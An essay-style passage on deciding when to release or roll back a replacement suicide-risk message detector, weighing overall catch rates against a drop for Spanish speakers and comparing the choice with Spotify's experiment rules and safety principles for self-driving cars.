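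Suppose the original test had contained no Spanish messages and the company was about to release the candidate to everyone. At 100,000 at-risk messages a year, about 96 Spanish ones arrive each week. In a silent run, the company would see about 17 a week that the incumbent flagged and the candidate missed. If the candidate instead handled a tenth of the traffic, it would miss fewer than two of these a week, and the people who wrote them would get no alert. The silent run would therefore reveal the problem about ten times faster, without harming anyone.

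Testing the candidate before it handles real traffic can't show how helpers cope with the new alerts, so it eventually has to take over some of that traffic. The company should keep running the incumbent in the background on the same messages, because otherwise it has almost no way to detect what the candidate misses. Possible rollback triggers include a queue longer than a set limit, a sharp fall in the share of messages flagged in any language, and a cluster of messages that only the incumbent caught.

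Rolling back should take less evidence than releasing, because a missed regression leaves people at risk without help, while an unnecessary return to an approved incumbent loses some time and some extra cases the replacement would have caught. But triggers can be too sensitive, and Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns against a check that goes off in every experiment. Rydberg also describes changes that help at first and stop helping within weeks, which is a reason to keep monitoring after the last stage.

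### Spotify's rule for online experiments

Companies that run many online experiments face a similar decision. Spotify's rule requires a clear improvement on at least one success metric and non-inferiority on every guardrail metric. Schultzberg and colleagues also give the full version, which adds that no metric may show a statistically significant decline and no check may find a fault in the experiment, such as groups of the wrong size.

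Requiring an improvement would be useful for safety components too, because it would block changes that help nobody. The improvement should benefit the people the component protects, because otherwise a lower computing bill would satisfy the requirement.

The rule protects only what the team lists as a guardrail. If the company chose the overall catch rate as its success metric and false alarms and response time as its guardrails, the candidate could pass despite the loss for Spanish speakers. A guardrail for Spanish speakers would stop it, and Rydberg says Spotify's teams can set guardrails for particular segments. Every guardrail compares the new version with the current one, so the rule has no safety floor.

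The condition about significant declines can make the margin irrelevant. In Spotify's page-loading example, the interval of 5 to 35 milliseconds is within the margin, and Spotify says the team can release the change. But the interval also excludes zero, so the change might count as a significant decline, depending on how strictly the team corrects for multiple tests. With enough data, any real loss would block release, which for a suicide-risk detector would be close to setting a margin of zero.

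In a non-inferiority test, the error rate limits harmful releases, and more power helps good changes pass. The same explanation is therefore wrong that more power reduces the chance of releasing a harmful change in such a test.

According to Rydberg, Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments. This is not a rate of harm, because it includes changes that only failed to improve anything. It is still a warning to safety teams, since all the rolled-back changes had passed an internal review.

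Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't suit every decision. When the main metric improves and a guardrail gets worse, Rydberg calls the choice a "judgment call", since the guardrail may be a poor measure of what users value. That is reasonable for a music service, but a safety team shouldn't have the same freedom to override a safety floor, because the people deciding usually want to launch.

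### When no split is possible

Now suppose the service can't tell the languages apart and running both detectors would overwhelm the helpers, so the company has to choose one detector for everyone. Rejecting the candidate would prevent 75 additional misses among Spanish speakers but give up 215 additional catches among English speakers, a net loss of 140 catches.

If only the total matters, the company should choose the candidate. People who didn't know which language they would write in would choose it too, because it lowers their chance of being missed from 10.0% to 8.6%.

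But people do know which language they write in, and for Spanish speakers the chance of being missed rises from 20% to 35%. A German government commission on self-driving cars considered a similar argument in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). It compared software that minimises casualties to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The commission accepted this reasoning only if the software reduces the risk to every road user equally, a condition the candidate doesn't meet.

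Spanish speakers also haven't agreed to the change. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) objects that risk management can transfer risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. It recommends questions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether people benefit from the risk they are exposed to, whether they have a say in it, and whether the decision-maker gains from it. Here, Spanish speakers don't benefit from the risk and have no say in it, and the decision-maker gains if the candidate is cheaper to run.

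Someone who favours the candidate can reply that refusing it also harms people without their consent. The 215 messages come from English speakers in danger, and a good average for their group does not help them. They can also argue that the rule simply protects whichever detector is already in use. If the candidate were in service and the company proposed switching to the old detector, adults would lose 2.5 points and teenagers 1.0, both within the margin, and Spanish speakers would gain 15. But the average would fall by 1.4 points, more than its 1-point margin, so the comparisons alone would reject that switch too.

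The floor makes up for this weakness in the comparisons, because its result is the same whichever detector is in service. Only the old detector meets the 75% floor for every segment. In this case the company should keep the old detector, because the candidate is well below the floor for Spanish speakers and its loss there is three times the margin.

That conclusion depends on how many catches the company would give up by refusing the candidate. If it were 2,000 instead of 140, a strict veto would be much harder to defend. The company might then, with the agreement of people who represent Spanish speakers, use the candidate temporarily and pay for more Spanish-speaking staff. Whatever it decides, it should publish both numbers, 140 and 75, so that others can challenge the choice.

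### Positive risk balance in automated driving

Regulators have debated the same problem for self-driving cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a self-driving car as having a positive risk balance if it is safer than a human-driven one, which usually means a lower death rate. A German commission made this a condition for licensing and added that introducing such cars may be ethically required if they can prevent harm, since every year of waiting means avoidable deaths.

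But the commission required more than a better total. It put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and prohibited offsetting one victim against another. Its members couldn't agree on emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save.

A group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, saying that no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should be at greater risk than with conventional driving. This applies to each new model or update, so a manufacturer can't justify a riskier one by pointing to an improvement across its whole fleet. Shorter traffic jams or lower emissions can't compensate for more injuries. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also argues that a net comparison with human drivers is insufficient,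 partly because it can hide a transfer of risk.

Supporters of the net comparison can answer that protecting every category separately could delay cars that would save many lives. Protecting each one separately is also very hard to test. The expert group says that conclusive statistics on deaths and injuries may take decades, and each category has fewer crashes than the total. The group proposes also using more frequent events, such as near-collisions and failures to recognise a traffic light. This speeds up testing only if these events predict serious injuries for the category in question.

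Under the experts' rule, an update could also be more dangerous for cyclists than the previous version and still comply, because the benchmark is conventional driving. The rule works like a floor for each category, and it would need a margin against the previous version to prevent such declines.

Regulation still relies mainly on comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules use human driving as the baseline and do not make clear how to handle anything beyond net accident statistics. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules require automated vehicles to at least match a competent human driver and manufacturers to keep monitoring them on the road.

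The British government began consulting on its own draft safety principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, the draft says self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and should "improve road safety in Great Britain for all". "For all" could mean overall safety or the safety of each group, and a vehicle that protects passengers at the expense of cyclists might satisfy only the first meaning. Another draft principle covers safe interaction with vulnerable road users in particular, which suggests that improving overall safety alone isn't meant to be enough.

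### When waiting does harm

Keeping the incumbent is a good fallback only while it works and remains available. In the hard case above, each week of delay means about 27 fewer catches, since 140 in 10,000 comes to 1,400 a year. If users adopted new slang and the incumbent's overall catch rate dropped to 70%, while the candidate still caught 91.4%, each week of delay would mean about 410 fewer catches. Waiting almost eight months to collect enough Spanish messages for a 2-point margin would then mean about 14,000 fewer.

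When the incumbent has fallen below the floor, the usual burden of proof no longer makes sense. The company should test both detectors on recent messages, because the incumbent's old score no longer reflects its performance. It could then release the candidate temporarily in any segment where the candidate clears the floor and has a higher measured catch rate than the incumbent, even if a full non-inferiority test would need more data. The remaining tests should have a deadline, after which the temporary approval ends unless the company openly renews it.

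Once the supplier retires the current detector, which catches 80% of Spanish speakers' messages, the only alternative to the candidate is no detector. The candidate catches 65%, which is better than nothing but still below the 75% floor. To reach the floor, other safeguards would have to catch about 29% of the Spanish messages the candidate misses, or roughly 500 of 1,750 a year.

Suppliers usually give notice before retiring a version, but the notice period may be shorter than eight months. The company should therefore start collecting messages from small segments before the supplier announces a date. It could also negotiate the right to keep running the old version until a replacement passes.

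A team that wants to skip the segment tests can easily abuse an emergency rule by describing any delay as dangerous. The plan should therefore define an emergency as either a measured failure, such as the upper confidence bound of the incumbent's catch rate falling below the floor, or a written retirement notice. Someone outside the development team should confirm that the condition holds before the shorter procedure applies.
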